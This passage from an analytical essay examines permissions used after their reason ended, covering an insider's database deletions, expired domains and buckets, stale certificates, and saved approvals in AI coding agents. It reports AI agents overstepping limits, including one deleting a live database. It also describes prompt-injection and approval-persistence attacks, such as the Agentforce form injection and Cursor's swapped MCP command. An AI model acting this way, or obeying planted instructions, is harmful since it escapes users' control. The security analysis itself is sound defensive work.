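The parent order is a better candidate for the lapsed permission. An order to buy 1,000 shares authorises the router to buy that many, and the permission ends once it has. On this view the permission lapsed within moments, nine years after Knight abandoned Power Peg, and the router kept acting on it. But a share count is a limit on scope, so buying the 1,001st share exceeds the order in the same way that reading the payroll exceeds a key for customer records. The exchanges also never saw the parent orders, and accepted the trades because of Knight's general access.

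The Knight Capital case resembles a lapsed permission but is a weak example of one. It is good evidence that abandoned abilities can come back into use by accident, but it is less useful for judging the harm of leaving them in place, because the size of the loss depended on the broken counter. If the counter had worked, Power Peg would probably have filled the 212 orders and stopped.

### The Opexus dismissals

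The clearest example of people knowingly using access they should have lost comes from a criminal case. Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, twin brothers, were engineers at Opexus, a Washington company that supplies software to more than 45 federal agencies and stores data for some of them. Both had pleaded guilty to hacking-related crimes in 2015 and gone to prison. Opexus fired them on 18 February 2025 after learning of their convictions. The charges became public that December, when the Justice Department announced their arrest in *Two Virginia Men Arrested for Conspiring to Destroy Government Databases*.

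The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2026) gives approximate times for these events. At 4:50 p.m., Opexus disabled Sohaib's Windows account. At 4:55 he tried to connect to the company network and failed, because Opexus had deactivated that connection too. In the same minute, Muneeb got in and told his brother that he was still connected. At 4:56 Muneeb began issuing commands to lock other users out of a government database and delete it. At 4:59 he asked an AI tool how to clear the system logs after deleting databases. By 5:52 he had deleted about 96 databases, many of them with records of freedom-of-information requests or sensitive investigative files.

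The brothers' user accounts are close to a controlled comparison. Opexus fired both men in the same meeting, and both tried to access the network five minutes later. The company had disabled only one of their accounts, and the brother whose account was still active got in.

The sources differ on the number of databases deleted and the timing. Bloomberg's report, reprinted as Claims Journal's *Hack of Contractor Was at Root of Massive Federal Data Breach* (2025), draws on an investigation by the security firm Mandiant, which counted fewer databases and found that Muneeb was deleting them while still on the call with human resources. That fits the indictment if the call continued after the company had told the brothers they were fired. The Justice Department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virginia Man* spreads the deletions over "several hours", which is harder to reconcile with the indictment's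 56 minutes. These differences don't affect the classification, because the servers still accepted Muneeb's commands after the job that was the reason for his access had ended.

This is a full case, and the courts have tested its evidence more thoroughly than the evidence for any other case in this group. A jury convicted Sohaib in May 2026 of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, among other charges. Muneeb had pleaded guilty in April to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud, according to the Justice Department's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*. He also signed a statement of facts admitting the 96 deletions, but by the time CSO Online published *Fired employee sought AI help to hide deletion* (2026), he was disputing the statement and trying to have the charges dismissed.

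Some of the brothers' conduct falls outside this category. On 1 February, more than two weeks before the firing, Sohaib looked up the password of someone who had filed a discrimination complaint and gave it to Muneeb. He was abusing access that his job still justified. The case of Maxwell Schultz, another dismissed worker, also falls outside the category because he used someone else's credential. After a company ended his contract in May 2021, he impersonated another contractor to get a login and reset about 2,500 passwords, according to the Justice Department's *Former contractor admits to hacking employer in retaliation for termination*. The impersonation suggests that his own login no longer worked.

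Ars Technica's *Twin brothers wipe 96 gov't databases minutes after being fired* (2026) notes that American companies often cut off employees' access before telling them they have lost their jobs. Opexus seems to have had a procedure too. In CyberScoop's *Opexus claims background checks missed red flags on twins accused of insider breach*, the company admitted that it had mishandled the dismissals and said it had retrained its human resources staff to follow its standard procedures, but it did not explain why it had disabled one account and missed the other. In February 2026, the chairman of the Senate HELP Committee (2026) wrote to ask why Opexus had not ended both men's access at once.

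### What the holders knew and why the rules failed

| Case | Did the holder know? | Was there a rule to end the access? | Why did the access continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant personalization | Unclear, and no source establishes use | No specific rule reported | Facebook closed the product and left the APIs open |
| 90-day limit | Probably not, in most cases | Yes, an automatic one | Facebook's systems failed to recognise some inactive users |
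| Knight Capital | The code could not, and staff did not notice | No written procedure for unused code | A technician missed one server |
| Opexus | Yes | Apparently, a standard procedure | The company disabled only one of two accounts |

The grantor knew that the reason had ended in every case except the 90-day limit, where Facebook's systems wrongly counted inactive people as active. Facebook had closed instant personalization itself, Knight had decided to stop using Power Peg, and Opexus had just fired the man whose account it left open. In these three cases, the decision to end something was clear, but the separate technical step that should have followed was missing or incomplete.

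The length of a lapse doesn't predict the damage either. Microsoft kept its access for about three years after the reason for it had ended, with no documented use, while Muneeb Akhter took six minutes to start deleting databases. The damage depended mostly on what the holder knew and wanted. A yearly review such as Facebook's checkup might have caught Microsoft's access, and a similar review of old code might have caught Power Peg, but even an hourly review at Opexus could have come too late to stop Akhter.

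## Permissions attached to a name whose owner changed

Muneeb Akhter deleted the databases through an account that Opexus had given him personally. Other permissions belong to whoever controls a name, such as a web or email address. A company may set its computers to install whatever updates they find at a certain web address, or a website may let anyone who can read the mail sent to a certain address reset a password. If the owner gives up the name and someone else takes it, the new owner gets the permission, even though it was granted because of the previous owner.

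Web domains and cloud storage names become available again when their owners stop paying for them or delete them. The next owner can then register the name openly, sometimes for a few dollars, without stealing or guessing anything.

### How an expired domain opens an account

A domain is the part of a web or email address that people rent by the year. The Python Package Index (PyPI) is a public collection of code that computers download, often automatically. PyPI's *Preventing Domain Resurrection Attacks* (2025) explains how someone could take over a maintainer's account there.

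1. A maintainer opens an account with an email address at her own domain. PyPI sends a link to the address, she clicks it, and PyPI records the address as verified.
2. Years later she stops paying for the domain. She typically has up to 45 days to renew it and another 30 to buy it back for a higher fee. Five days after that, anyone can register it.
3. A stranger registers the domain and sets up a mail server, which now receives everything sent to her old address.
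4. The stranger asks PyPI for a password reset. PyPI sends the link to the verified address, and the stranger clicks it.
5. The stranger publishes a new version of her package, and computers that rely on the package install it.

Each check works as designed. The address belonged to the maintainer when PyPI verified it, and PyPI sends the reset link to the address on file. A second login step would stop most such attempts, and every PyPI account active since the start of 2024 has one. The vulnerable accounts are older, dormant ones, whose owners are probably also the most likely to let a domain lapse.

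The attack has succeeded at least once. In 2022 an unidentified attacker bought the domain used for a package called ctx and used it to deliver malware, according to TechRadar's *PyPl is blocking hundreds of expired domains to halt malware attacks*. This is a full case because PyPI trusted the email address on the basis that the maintainer controlled it, which was no longer true. Far more accounts are at risk than are known to have been attacked. *What are Weak Links in the npm Supply Chain?* (2021) examined the equivalent store for JavaScript and found 2,818 maintainers whose email addresses were at expired domains. It counted addresses published with the packages, which can differ from the ones on the accounts.

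PyPI now checks daily whether the domains in its users' email addresses are expiring. If a domain reaches the 30-day buy-back period, PyPI stops treating the address as verified and will not send password resets to it. More than 1,800 addresses lost their verified status this way between early June and mid-August 2025. PyPI can usually act before a stranger could register the domain, but it does not detect ordinary sales, because it assumes that both parties agreed to the transfer. Even an agreed sale can put users at risk. *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (Thottungal Valapu, Jonker and Sommese, 2026) mentions someone who bought a company that made a popular WordPress plugin, then published new versions with a hidden backdoor.

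### Attacks through abandoned web addresses

In 2022 a developer published AgreeTo, a meeting scheduler for Outlook, in Microsoft's add-in store, and later abandoned it. The store keeps a manifest, a short file with the address of the add-in's web page, and Outlook loads whatever is at that address into its sidebar. AgreeTo's page was on Vercel, the hosting company from the Context.ai case. After the address became available for anyone to claim, an attacker took it and put up a fake Microsoft login page.

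Koi Security, which uncovered the attack, gained access to the channel the attacker used to collect the data and recovered more than 4,000 stolen Microsoft credentials, as well as credit card numbers and answers to banking security questions. The Hacker News (2026) reported the findings in February. Microsoft reviews and signs an add-in's manifest but does not keep checking the page it points to, according to Windows Report's *Hackers Hijack Outlook Add-In to Steal 4,000+ Microsoft Accounts*. The attacker could therefore replace the page without changing the manifest. A user's approval of an AI agent's tool can fail in a similar way if someone later changes the tool's configuration.

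AgreeTo is a complete example of a permission used after its reason ended. Microsoft let the page into Outlook because it was a scheduling tool from a developer whose submission Microsoft had reviewed. That reason ended when the developer gave up the project and the address. Outlook kept loading the page, and the attacker used that permission.

*What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (2025) cites the domain of an analytics service that closed in 2014. Attackers registered the domain and used it to serve code that steals card details. A 2022 report found that more than 40 online shops were affected. Their pages were evidently still loading code from the domain after the service had closed.

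### Demonstrations by security researchers

The largest numbers come from researchers who took over abandoned names to see what would happen. In August 2024 the security company watchTowr paid about $20 for the domain where the WHOIS server for all .mobi domains used to be. A WHOIS server answers queries about who has registered a domain. *Hackers break .mobi after Whois domain expires* (Murphy, 2024) reports that Identity Digital, the company that runs .mobi, now uses a server at another address, and that the old domain expired in December 2023.

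Many programs have the addresses of WHOIS servers written into their code, because there is no good standard way to look them up. Programs that nobody had updated still sent their queries to the old address. watchTowr's *We Spent $20 To Achieve RCE* reports 2.5 million queries within about five days from more than 135,000 systems, including government and military mail servers. watchTowr's server answered each query by listing watchTowr as the owner of the domain in question.

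The most serious finding involved certificate authorities, which issue the certificates that browsers use to recognise genuine websites. Before issuing one, an authority checks that the applicant controls the domain, and some did so by emailing the contact listed in WHOIS. watchTowr listed its own email address as the contact for microsoft.mobi and applied to GlobalSign, a large authority, which offered to send the confirmation email to that address. watchTowr stopped there, so it did not prove that it could have obtained the certificate, though no obvious obstacle remained. Another authority, Entrust, was querying the correct WHOIS server.

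This is a full case, although watchTowr did no harm. The reason for trusting the old address ended when the registry moved its server. The mistake of still trusting it was harmless until the domain expired some years later, because nobody else could use the address before then.

watchTowr's *8 Million Requests Later*, published in February 2025, applies the same idea to cloud storage. Amazon's S3 service keeps files in "buckets", and the name of a bucket forms part of its web address. If the owner deletes a bucket, anyone with an Amazon account can register the name. From November 2024, watchTowr searched for references to missing buckets that had apparently belonged to governments, large companies or major open-source projects. It registered about 150 of them, for a total of $420.85 according to SANS NewsBites' *Abandoned AWS S3 Buckets Threaten Supply Chain* (2025). It then logged which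 files people and programs asked for, and from which internet addresses, without sending back anything malicious.

In two months the buckets received more than 8 million requests. Some were for software updates, ready-to-run programs and virtual machine images. One maker's network security appliances seemed to be requesting their starting configuration, and an attacker who answered those requests would have gained control of the appliances. More than a million requests were for files that control how developers' tools assemble software. They came from government and military networks, banks and what appeared to be a payment company's card-processing servers.

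Some of the names had long been out of use. The emscripten project, which makes a tool for programmers, removed one bucket from its instructions in March 2015, and requests for its installer were still arriving more than nine years later. Requests for files belonging to Houseparty, a social network that closed in 2021, came from almost 3,000 internet addresses.

The number of potential victims is smaller than the 8 million requests, because a single computer that checks for updates every hour would send more than 1,400 requests in two months. Many programs would also have rejected a malicious file. The Linux update tools apt and yum check that the software's maker has signed each package, and Sparkle, an updater for Mac applications, checks that the new version comes from the same developer as the old one. Other programs, including some scripts for building virtual machines, ran whatever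 they downloaded. The title of watchTowr's report compares the danger with the SolarWinds attack, in which hackers hid malicious code in a software company's updates. The SANS Internet Storm Center called this "hyperbole" but agreed that the problem is real.

The buckets are a partial case because, although thousands of systems still requested files from the old names, watchTowr never tested which of them would have run a malicious one. Amazon has since made nearly all of the names unavailable. Schneier (2025), in *Delivering Malware Through Abandoned Amazon S3 Buckets*, points out that a developer who gives up a bucket also can no longer use it to send a fix to the programs that still rely on it.

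A domain name can also have permission to receive data. In 2025 the security firm Noma tested Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents, by hiding instructions in a web form that businesses use to collect sales enquiries (The Hacker News, 2025). An agent that later processed the form could be tricked into putting customers' email addresses into a link to an outside image, which would send them to the owner of the image's domain. Salesforce limited such links to a list of trusted domains, but one of these, my-salesforce-cms.com, had expired and was for sale, according to Salesforce Ben. The hidden instructions made the agent a confused deputy, and the expired domain's place on the trusted list was a lapsed permission. Noma reported the flaw on 28 July, and Salesforce added new controls on 8 September, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM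 Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*. Salesforce also took back the domain.

### Certificates that stay with the previous owner

With website certificates, the previous owner of a domain keeps a permission that should have gone to the new one. A certificate links the domain to a cryptographic key, and whoever applied for the certificate keeps the secret half of the key. If the domain changes owners before the certificate expires, the previous owner can still pass a browser's check as the genuine site. To exploit this, they would also need to divert visitors, for example by controlling a network the visitors use.

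Ma, Faulkenberry and colleagues (2023), in *Stale TLS Certificates*, measured how often a certificate remains valid after its domain changes owner. They compared 5 billion certificates from public logs with registration records for .com and .net domains. They counted a certificate as stale if it was still valid when the domain received a new creation date. They found 7.7 million stale certificates for 3.6 million domains, in records that ended in July 2021. Half remained valid for at least 90 days after the change. The true numbers are probably higher, because a domain sold before it expires keeps its creation date.

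An authority can revoke a certificate early, but Chrome and Edge generally do not check for this, so Ma and colleagues focus mainly on shorter certificate lifetimes as a remedy. They also studied websites that leave Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for other sites and holds the keys to many of their certificates. In three months of 2022, about 695,000 domains left while Cloudflare still held a working key for them. The domains had not changed owners. Cloudflare's reason for holding the keys ended when they stopped using its service, as in the case of SpyCloud and Drift.

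The study has no data on whether anyone misused a stale certificate. In a random sample of 100,000 affected domains, about 1 percent were linked to malware or phishing while the previous owner's certificate was valid. Criminals therefore hold some of the keys, but they may never have used them against the new owners.

Thottungal Valapu and colleagues came a little closer to measuring use. They followed certificates for newly registered domains from October 2025 to April 2026 and contacted the servers every day. About 7,300 certificates were still in use on a server after someone had registered the domain again. That could be an attack or just an old server that nobody switched off, so the certificates are a partial case.

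The same study covers Maven Central, a store of Java code where developers prove once that they control a domain and may then publish under its name. About 15 percent of the 31,853 names belonged to domains that had since expired or changed hands, compared with 2.7 percent of the certificates, which expire automatically. For 214 of the names, someone published new versions after the domain had been registered again. The publisher may have been the original developer, whose reason for having the permission had arguably not ended. Domains are used partly to keep two projects from choosing the same name, and developers who stop paying for a domain still wrote the code.

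### Sign-in accounts of failed startups

A startup that closes often leaves behind accounts with other companies' services. Ayrey, who heads the security company Truffle Security, bought one such startup's domain and found that a buyer could re-create former employees' email accounts with Google (*Millions of Accounts Vulnerable due to Google’s OAuth Flaw*). The re-created accounts didn't contain the old emails, but "Sign in with Google" opened the employees' accounts at Slack, Zoom and ChatGPT, and in personnel systems that held Social Security numbers.

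When someone signs in this way, Google sends the service several details about them, including their email address, their company's domain and a code called "sub", which identifies the Google account itself. A service that checks only the first two can't distinguish a re-created account from the original.

Ayrey estimates that more than 10 million accounts are exposed. The estimate assigns ten employees to each of about 100,000 failed startups whose domains were for sale, and ten services to each employee. Only the number of domains was counted. Ayrey also says that half of startups use Google for email, which would halve the total.

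Ayrey told Google about the problem on 30 September 2024, and two days later Google declined to fix it. In December, after a conference had accepted Ayrey's talk on the subject, Google reopened the report and paid a $1,337 reward. It later told SecurityWeek that no fix was necessary (*Google OAuth Flaw Leads to Account Takeover When Domain Ownership Changes*). Google says that startups that close should delete their accounts with other services, and that those services should identify users by the "sub" code.

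Ayrey replies that services can't rely on the code, quoting an unnamed engineer at a large technology company who said that it changes in about 0.04 percent of logins. Google said it had no evidence of this. Even if the engineer is right, a service could still defend itself by using the code and asking for further proof in the one login in 2,500 where it doesn't match, though this would inconvenience hundreds of people a week at the engineer's company. This is a full case because Ayrey logged in to accounts that existed for jobs that had ended when the company did. Ayrey does not report any criminal doing the same.

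### Whether anyone granted the new owner anything

A critic could object that these are cases of mistaken identity, because nobody gave the new owners permission for anything. Microsoft reviewed a developer's scheduling tool and never dealt with the attacker. The shops had chosen an analytics company. Even the token stolen at Klue was a permission that Klue had once given to someone, whereas the buyer of an expired domain has bought only a name. On this view, the answer to the first of the five questions is no, and none of these incidents involves a lapsed permission.

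Suppose a script tells a computer to download an installer from a certain bucket and run it. The script names the bucket but not the emscripten project, so it lets whoever controls the bucket decide what runs on the computer. This grants permission to anyone who fits a description, as when a landlord tells a porter to give the parcels for flat 4 to whoever lives there. If the tenants move out, a porter who gives their parcels to the new tenants is following instructions. *DNS Domain Name Integrations* (2026), a draft from the IETF, which writes internet standards, places the duty on the trusting system, which should have a documented way to handle a domain whose status has changed.

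The reply is weakest as an account of what people meant. The engineer who wrote the script wanted emscripten's installer and probably never considered who might own the bucket ten years later, so it is a stretch to say that the engineer granted something to every future owner. The rule describes how the computer behaves, which is enough to find and fix the problem but a poor basis for blaming anyone.

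It also fits some of watchTowr's examples better than others. A Linux computer that uses apt requests updates from the bucket but installs them only if the signature is valid, so its configuration trusts a key rather than the bucket, and the bucket's new owner gains little. A 2012 software patch notice on the website of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, linked to another bucket. A link gives its target no power until a reader downloads the file and runs it, and counting links as grants would make much of the web a collection of lapsed permissions.

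One storage bucket's address in the installation instructions for Anaconda, a software package, may have been a typing error. watchTowr could not establish whether Anaconda's developers had ever owned the bucket. If they had not, the bucket had no earlier owner, so the reason for trusting it could not have ended with a change of ownership.

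## Saved approvals in AI coding agents

Saved approvals in AI coding agents share a weakness with the abandoned storage buckets, whose names stayed the same while their owners changed. The agent framework stores part of a command's text, and that text can keep matching new commands long after the task is over or the files it refers to have changed.

### From one answer to a stored rule

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can show the user a prompt before it runs a command. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, the command is `npm test`, which runs a project's tests. The user can say yes, say no, hand such decisions to an automated check, or choose "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *". The asterisk stands for any further text, so this last option also approves longer commands that begin with `npm test`.

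When Claude Code asks for permission to run a command, answering "yes" allows it once. Choosing "don't ask again" adds a rule to a settings file in the project, and the rule applies to every later session there. Approvals to edit files, however, end with the session. Claude Code enforces the rules rather than the model, so telling the model to stop running the tests may change what it tries to do, but the rule that allows them stays until someone removes it from the settings.

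The vendors have carefully defined what a rule covers. In Claude Code, a rule for `ls *`, which lists files, does not match `lsof`, a different program. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, splits simple chains of commands and checks each part. OpenAI's *Rules* gives the example of a harmless `git add` followed by a command to delete everything on the disk. A rule that allows `git add` does not allow the deletion.

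All of this concerns the scope of an approval, not whether the task is still under way. A Codex rule can include a "justification", a note on why the rule exists. Codex may show the note to the user, but it determines whether a rule applies by comparing the command with the stored pattern. Zhang and colleagues found that when a user creates a rule by answering a prompt, Codex doesn't keep the reason, the task or the project.

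### What a rule keeps of a command

Suppose an agent asks to run `chmod 644 note.txt` and the user chooses "always allow". The program `chmod` changes who may use a file, and `644` lets the owner edit it and everyone else on the computer read it. Zhang and colleagues found four agents that save this kind of approval as a reusable rule, and each keeps a different amount of the command.

| Kind of rule | Agent | What the rule keeps | What it drops | A later command that passes |
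|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool name | Goose | The shell tool | The whole command | `rm -r photos`, which deletes a folder |
| Command root | Gemini CLI | `chmod` | The setting and the file | `chmod 777 payroll.csv`, which lets anyone edit the file |
| Command prefix | Codex | `chmod 644` | The file | `chmod 644 passwords.txt`, which lets everyone read the file |
| Exact command | OpenCode | `chmod 644 note.txt` | The file's contents and the task | The same command, after the user has put passwords in note.txt |

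The Codex row is based on a two-word prefix. A prefix can also be a single word, which makes the rule as broad as Gemini CLI's. One Codex rule in the study is just `python3`, which would allow any Python program to run.

Zhang and colleagues used each agent's source code to trace how a user's answer becomes a stored rule and how the agent later uses that rule. They then created rules through the normal approval process, changed one feature of a command at a time, and recorded whether the agent asked for approval again. They repeated the test across tasks and sessions to see how long the rules lasted.

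Codex keeps its saved rules in a file that belongs to the user, so an approval from one project also works in the next. OpenAI documents this as intended, because it lets future runs skip the prompt. A saved rule also lets the command run outside the sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what commands can touch. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, the sandbox blocked an attempt to write a file outside the project, but the mode Codex selects after matching a saved rule allowed it. They tested the matching and the writing separately, so the results are evidence of how each part behaves, not a record of a complete attack.

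Goose's entry includes the tool's name but not the project. Google's agent, Gemini CLI, saves slightly more context. According to Google's *Policy engine*, choosing "Allow for all future sessions" creates a rule that applies in the user's current mode and any more permissive one. An approval given in the standard mode therefore doesn't carry over to the read-only planning mode.

The other four agents in the study don't create reusable rules of this kind. Cline and Continue control access through settings, OpenHands limits an approval to one conversation, and Aider stores refusals.

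The entry for OpenCode is the least certain. Zhang and colleagues examined version 1.18.29 and found that it stores the exact command for the project. But according to OpenCode's *Permissions* page for version 1, an "always" approval lasts only for the current session and typically covers a prefix such as `git status*`. According to the version 2 page, the approval also covers a prefix but is saved permanently for the project. The documentation may be out of date or the study's description may be simplified, but users of version 2 can expect a broader rule than the one in the table.

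### How fast the rules add up

One saved rule matters little if later work never matches it. To measure how much the rules accumulate, Zhang and colleagues used Terminal-Bench, a collection of command-line tasks for testing agents. They built up the rules that a given number of harmless tasks would leave behind, then checked those rules against actions from outside that history. Their measure is a conditional probability:

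Pr(the agent allows the action with the saved rules | it would not allow it without them)

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose there are 100 later actions, and 40 of them need no approval because they only read files. The condition excludes these 40. If saved rules allow 15 of the remaining 60, the result is 15/60, or 0.25. Without the condition it would be 55/100, but 40 of those 55 actions would have run without a saved approval.

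For Goose the figure was 1.00 after a single task, meaning that every action that would have needed approval now ran without a prompt. This is expected when approving one shell command approves all later ones. Gemini CLI went from 0.12 after one task to 0.44 after two and 0.84 after 64. After 64 tasks, Codex reached only 0.12 and OpenCode 0.11.

Codex and OpenCode had similar figures, even though a prefix rule covers more commands than an exact-command rule. The figures depend on how often later commands resemble earlier ones as well as on the kind of rule, and even a short prefix may seldom recur in a collection of unrelated tasks. A developer who works on one project for months probably repeats commands far more often, so the low figures for the two agents with narrower rules could be too low for ordinary use.

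These figures measure whether the system would still accept a permission, the fourth of the five questions, for actions that nobody had yet taken. They don't count lapsed permissions. The second and third questions depend on what the user meant by "always". A user who always allows `git status`, which only displays the state of a project, will have just as good a reason next year, but if the user clicks the same button to get through an afternoon's database migration, the reason ends that afternoon. The agent stores the same kind of rule in both cases. Goose's 1.00 is therefore an upper limit on the share of actions that could pass under a lapsed approval in these tasks, and the true share could be much lower.

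### Same command, different effect

The last row of the table shows why an exact match is not enough. A user might approve `chmod 644 note.txt` when the file holds a shopping list, then later add passwords to it and restrict access to the owner. If the agent proposes the same command again, it matches the saved approval and runs, making the passwords readable to everyone on the computer.

Many commands depend even more on things outside their text. For example, `npm test` runs whatever the project's settings define as its tests. Zhang and colleagues list five things that can change while the command stays the same: the program the name refers to, the contents of a script, a library the script loads, a configuration file, and the project or folder in which the command runs. The user may have looked at some of these before approving the command, but the rule records none of them. Zhang and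 colleagues call this "lossily compiled" consent, by analogy with file formats that discard detail to save space.

In the paper's attack tests, approvals saved during harmless tasks raised the success rate of later attacks by 24.9 percentage points on average across three production agents.

Zhang and colleagues also compared approval policies using AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated email, banking and travel bookings. They gave every policy the same history of 64 harmless tasks. The ranges below cover the four language models for which saved approvals made a clear difference.

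| What an earlier approval covers | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Any use of the same tool | 11.4% to 35.1% |
| The same tool and a similar target, such as an email address at the same domain | 1.6% to 11.6% |
| The same tool and exactly the same target | 1.2% to 3.9% |
| What an automatic policy, Progent, judges the current task to need | 0% to 0.9% |
| Only actions that belong to the current task (PAuth) | 0% |
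| Nothing, because the agent saves no approvals | 0% |

Narrower matching removed most of the danger, and what remained under exact matching is the gap described above. Attacks on the other two models almost never succeeded under any policy, because those models rarely attempted the harmful action. Saved approvals did not make any model more likely to attempt it. The model doesn't see the stored rules, which only determine whether its attempt goes through.

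The zero for PAuth is less impressive than it looks because in every test the harmful action lay outside the current task. A policy that allows only the current task's actions was bound to block it, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Progent's result is more informative because it relies on a language model to work out what a task needs, and the model could have got it wrong. Both approaches share a drawback, which is that if approvals end with the task, the user must answer the same questions again in the next one, which saving approvals was supposed to avoid. Santos-Grueiro's capabilities would end even sooner, since they close with a single step of the task.

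Zhang and colleagues would prefer to keep reusable approvals, but have each rule record the facts that gave the command its meaning, and have the agent ask again when those facts change. They leave open which facts a rule needs. A rule for `chmod 644 note.txt` would have to record something about the file's contents, but if it lapsed at every edit, the user would soon be annoyed by requests to reapprove the command after harmless changes, such as edits to a shopping list.

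### Three published flaws

Vendors have already had to fix some forms of misplaced trust in coding agents. Zhang and colleagues cite flaws in Codex and Gemini CLI as cases where authorization persisted from earlier use, but the original reports describe different problems. A flaw in Cursor is a much better example of this persistence.

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI agent. A project can include a file that lists outside tools for the agent, each with a name and a command that starts it on the user's computer. The entries follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Cursor asked the user to approve each entry once. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, report that Cursor attached the approval to the entry's name and never checked whether the command had changed. Anyone who could edit a shared project could replace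 a command that a colleague had approved, and Cursor would run the new one on the colleague's computer without asking again.

The three researchers, at the security company Check Point, reported the flaw to Cursor on 16 July 2025. Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July, which requires approval again after any change to an entry, even an added space. MITRE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025), the official record of the flaw, lists versions up to 1.2.4 as affected.

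This is a full case, although the only recorded use is the researchers' own demonstration. The user approved an entry because its command was harmless, that reason ended when someone changed the command, and Cursor kept accepting the approval. The Outlook add-in AgreeTo failed in the same way. Microsoft had reviewed its manifest, which stayed the same while the page it pointed to changed. Cursor's fix is stricter than necessary, because it requires new approval even for an added space, which can't make a command dangerous. But developers probably edit such entries far less often than they run commands, so there should be few extra prompts.

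The flaw in Codex looks similar but began earlier in the process. Mill and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-61260 — OpenAI Codex CLI*, found that Codex could load its configuration from the folder of the project it was working on and then start the tools listed there without asking the user. It trusted the configuration because of its location and did not check again when the contents changed. OpenAI's fix, released in version 0.23.0 on 20 August 2025, stops project files from silently redirecting Codex to their own configuration. The US National Vulnerability Database entry, *CVE-2025-61260 Detail*, lists version 0.23.0 as affected, but Mill and Vanunu tested the fix in that version and found it effective.

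Codex is a partial case at best, because no user had given an approval that could later lapse. Its main fault was that it didn't ask for approval at the start. A team's review of a harmless configuration before accepting it into the project could count as approval, and Mill and Vanunu point out that someone could replace the file afterwards. But Codex had no record of any review and would have run an unreviewed file too.

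The third advisory, GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), covers two faults in Gemini CLI and gives them the highest possible severity score, 10.0. The first affected unattended automated runs, such as those that check code sent in by strangers. In these runs, Gemini CLI automatically trusted the folder it was working in and loaded settings from it. The second affected "yolo" mode, which approves every tool automatically. Users could still list the few commands the agent was allowed to run, but Gemini CLI ignored the details of the list in this mode, so permission for one harmless command allowed any command.

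Since version 0.39.1, Gemini CLI has required someone to mark a folder as trusted before an automated run uses its settings, and it has applied the user's allowlist in yolo mode too. Before that, automated runs treated folders as trusted when nobody had approved them, and yolo mode treated a narrow permission as a broad one. Neither fault involved a permission used after its reason had ended, because nobody had given permission in the first case and the reason still held in the second.

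### Why agents save approvals at all

An agent that asked about every command would avoid lapsed approvals, but it would also be slow and tiring to use. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* gives speed as the reason for allow rules, which let common harmless commands run without approval and leave review for the risky ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of prompts and, over time, stopped looking closely at what they were accepting. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure had risen to 97 percent.

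An Anthropic experiment provides better evidence of carelessness than a high acceptance rate does, since most commands are presumably fine. The 1,053 paid testers knew they were taking part in a coding study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

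If those results hold for ordinary users, they weaken the case against saved approvals. A rule that suppresses a prompt removes a check that would have caught roughly one dangerous command in seven, so the loss of protection is smaller than Goose's 1.00 suggests. Fewer prompts may also leave people more alert for the ones that remain. But if a tired user wrongly approves the fiftieth prompt by picking "don't ask again" instead of a plain yes, the mistake also applies to later sessions.

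Anthropic had a product to promote when it published the experiment. Its auto mode replaces most prompts with a classifier, an AI model that judges each action, and the classifier blocked 89 percent of the same dangerous commands. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, and developers may be more careful with their own code. It is harder to explain the fall in vigilance over a session by these low stakes, since they didn't change during the session.

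Users often save very broad approvals. In June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written their own rule for shell commands. Five percent of users allowed every shell command, and another 43 percent allowed any program in a language such as Python, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent. Claude Code was not among the eight agents in the study by Zhang and colleagues, but judging by these figures, many of its users have rules about as broad as Goose's.

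Vendors mostly leave users to clear out old rules. Goose's *Managing Tool Permissions* advises users to review their permissions as their tasks change, and OpenCode advises them to remove broad approvals they no longer need. NIST asks organisations for the same kind of periodic review, but the vendors' advice sets no schedule and makes no one responsible for it.

In auto mode, Claude Code still checks saved rules before the classifier, so a command that matches a narrow rule runs without further review. But it ignores rules that would allow almost any program to run. The ignored rules stay in the settings file and apply again when the user switches to another mode. Anthropic concedes that its list of these broad rules will inevitably be incomplete.

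The classifier can also mistake an old approval for consent to a new action. Anthropic tested it on 52 real agent actions that went beyond what the user wanted, and it allowed 17 percent of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to, in some cases because the user had approved a similar action earlier.

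## AI agents that went beyond the purpose or limits of their access

A coding agent's saved approvals last because the framework stores them outside the conversation. But a user's limits, such as "ask me first" or "change nothing today", often exist only as text in the conversation, and a credential's purpose may be known only to whoever created it. In several of the best-known AI incidents of 2025 and 2026, an agent had working access, but the software didn't enforce the purpose or limits of that access.

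Reports on these incidents often treat two kinds of failure as one. In *off-purpose use*, an agent uses a credential for something other than what its owner created it for. In a *lost limit*, an agent keeps its access but violates a restriction the user set, either because the restriction is no longer in the text the model works from or because the model doesn't follow it.

When an AI agent goes beyond the purpose or limits of its access, whether it has used a lapsed permission usually depends on when the limit was set. Suppose the company in the migration example tells its contractor on the first day to read the customer tables but not change them. Any change is then outside the permission it granted, like the 1,001st share in the Knight Capital case. If the company instead allows changes in the first week and forbids them in the second, it has withdrawn part of its consent, and a change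 in the second week uses a permission whose reason has ended.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On the afternoon of 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the company's live database. About a day later, its founder, Jer Crane, described what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

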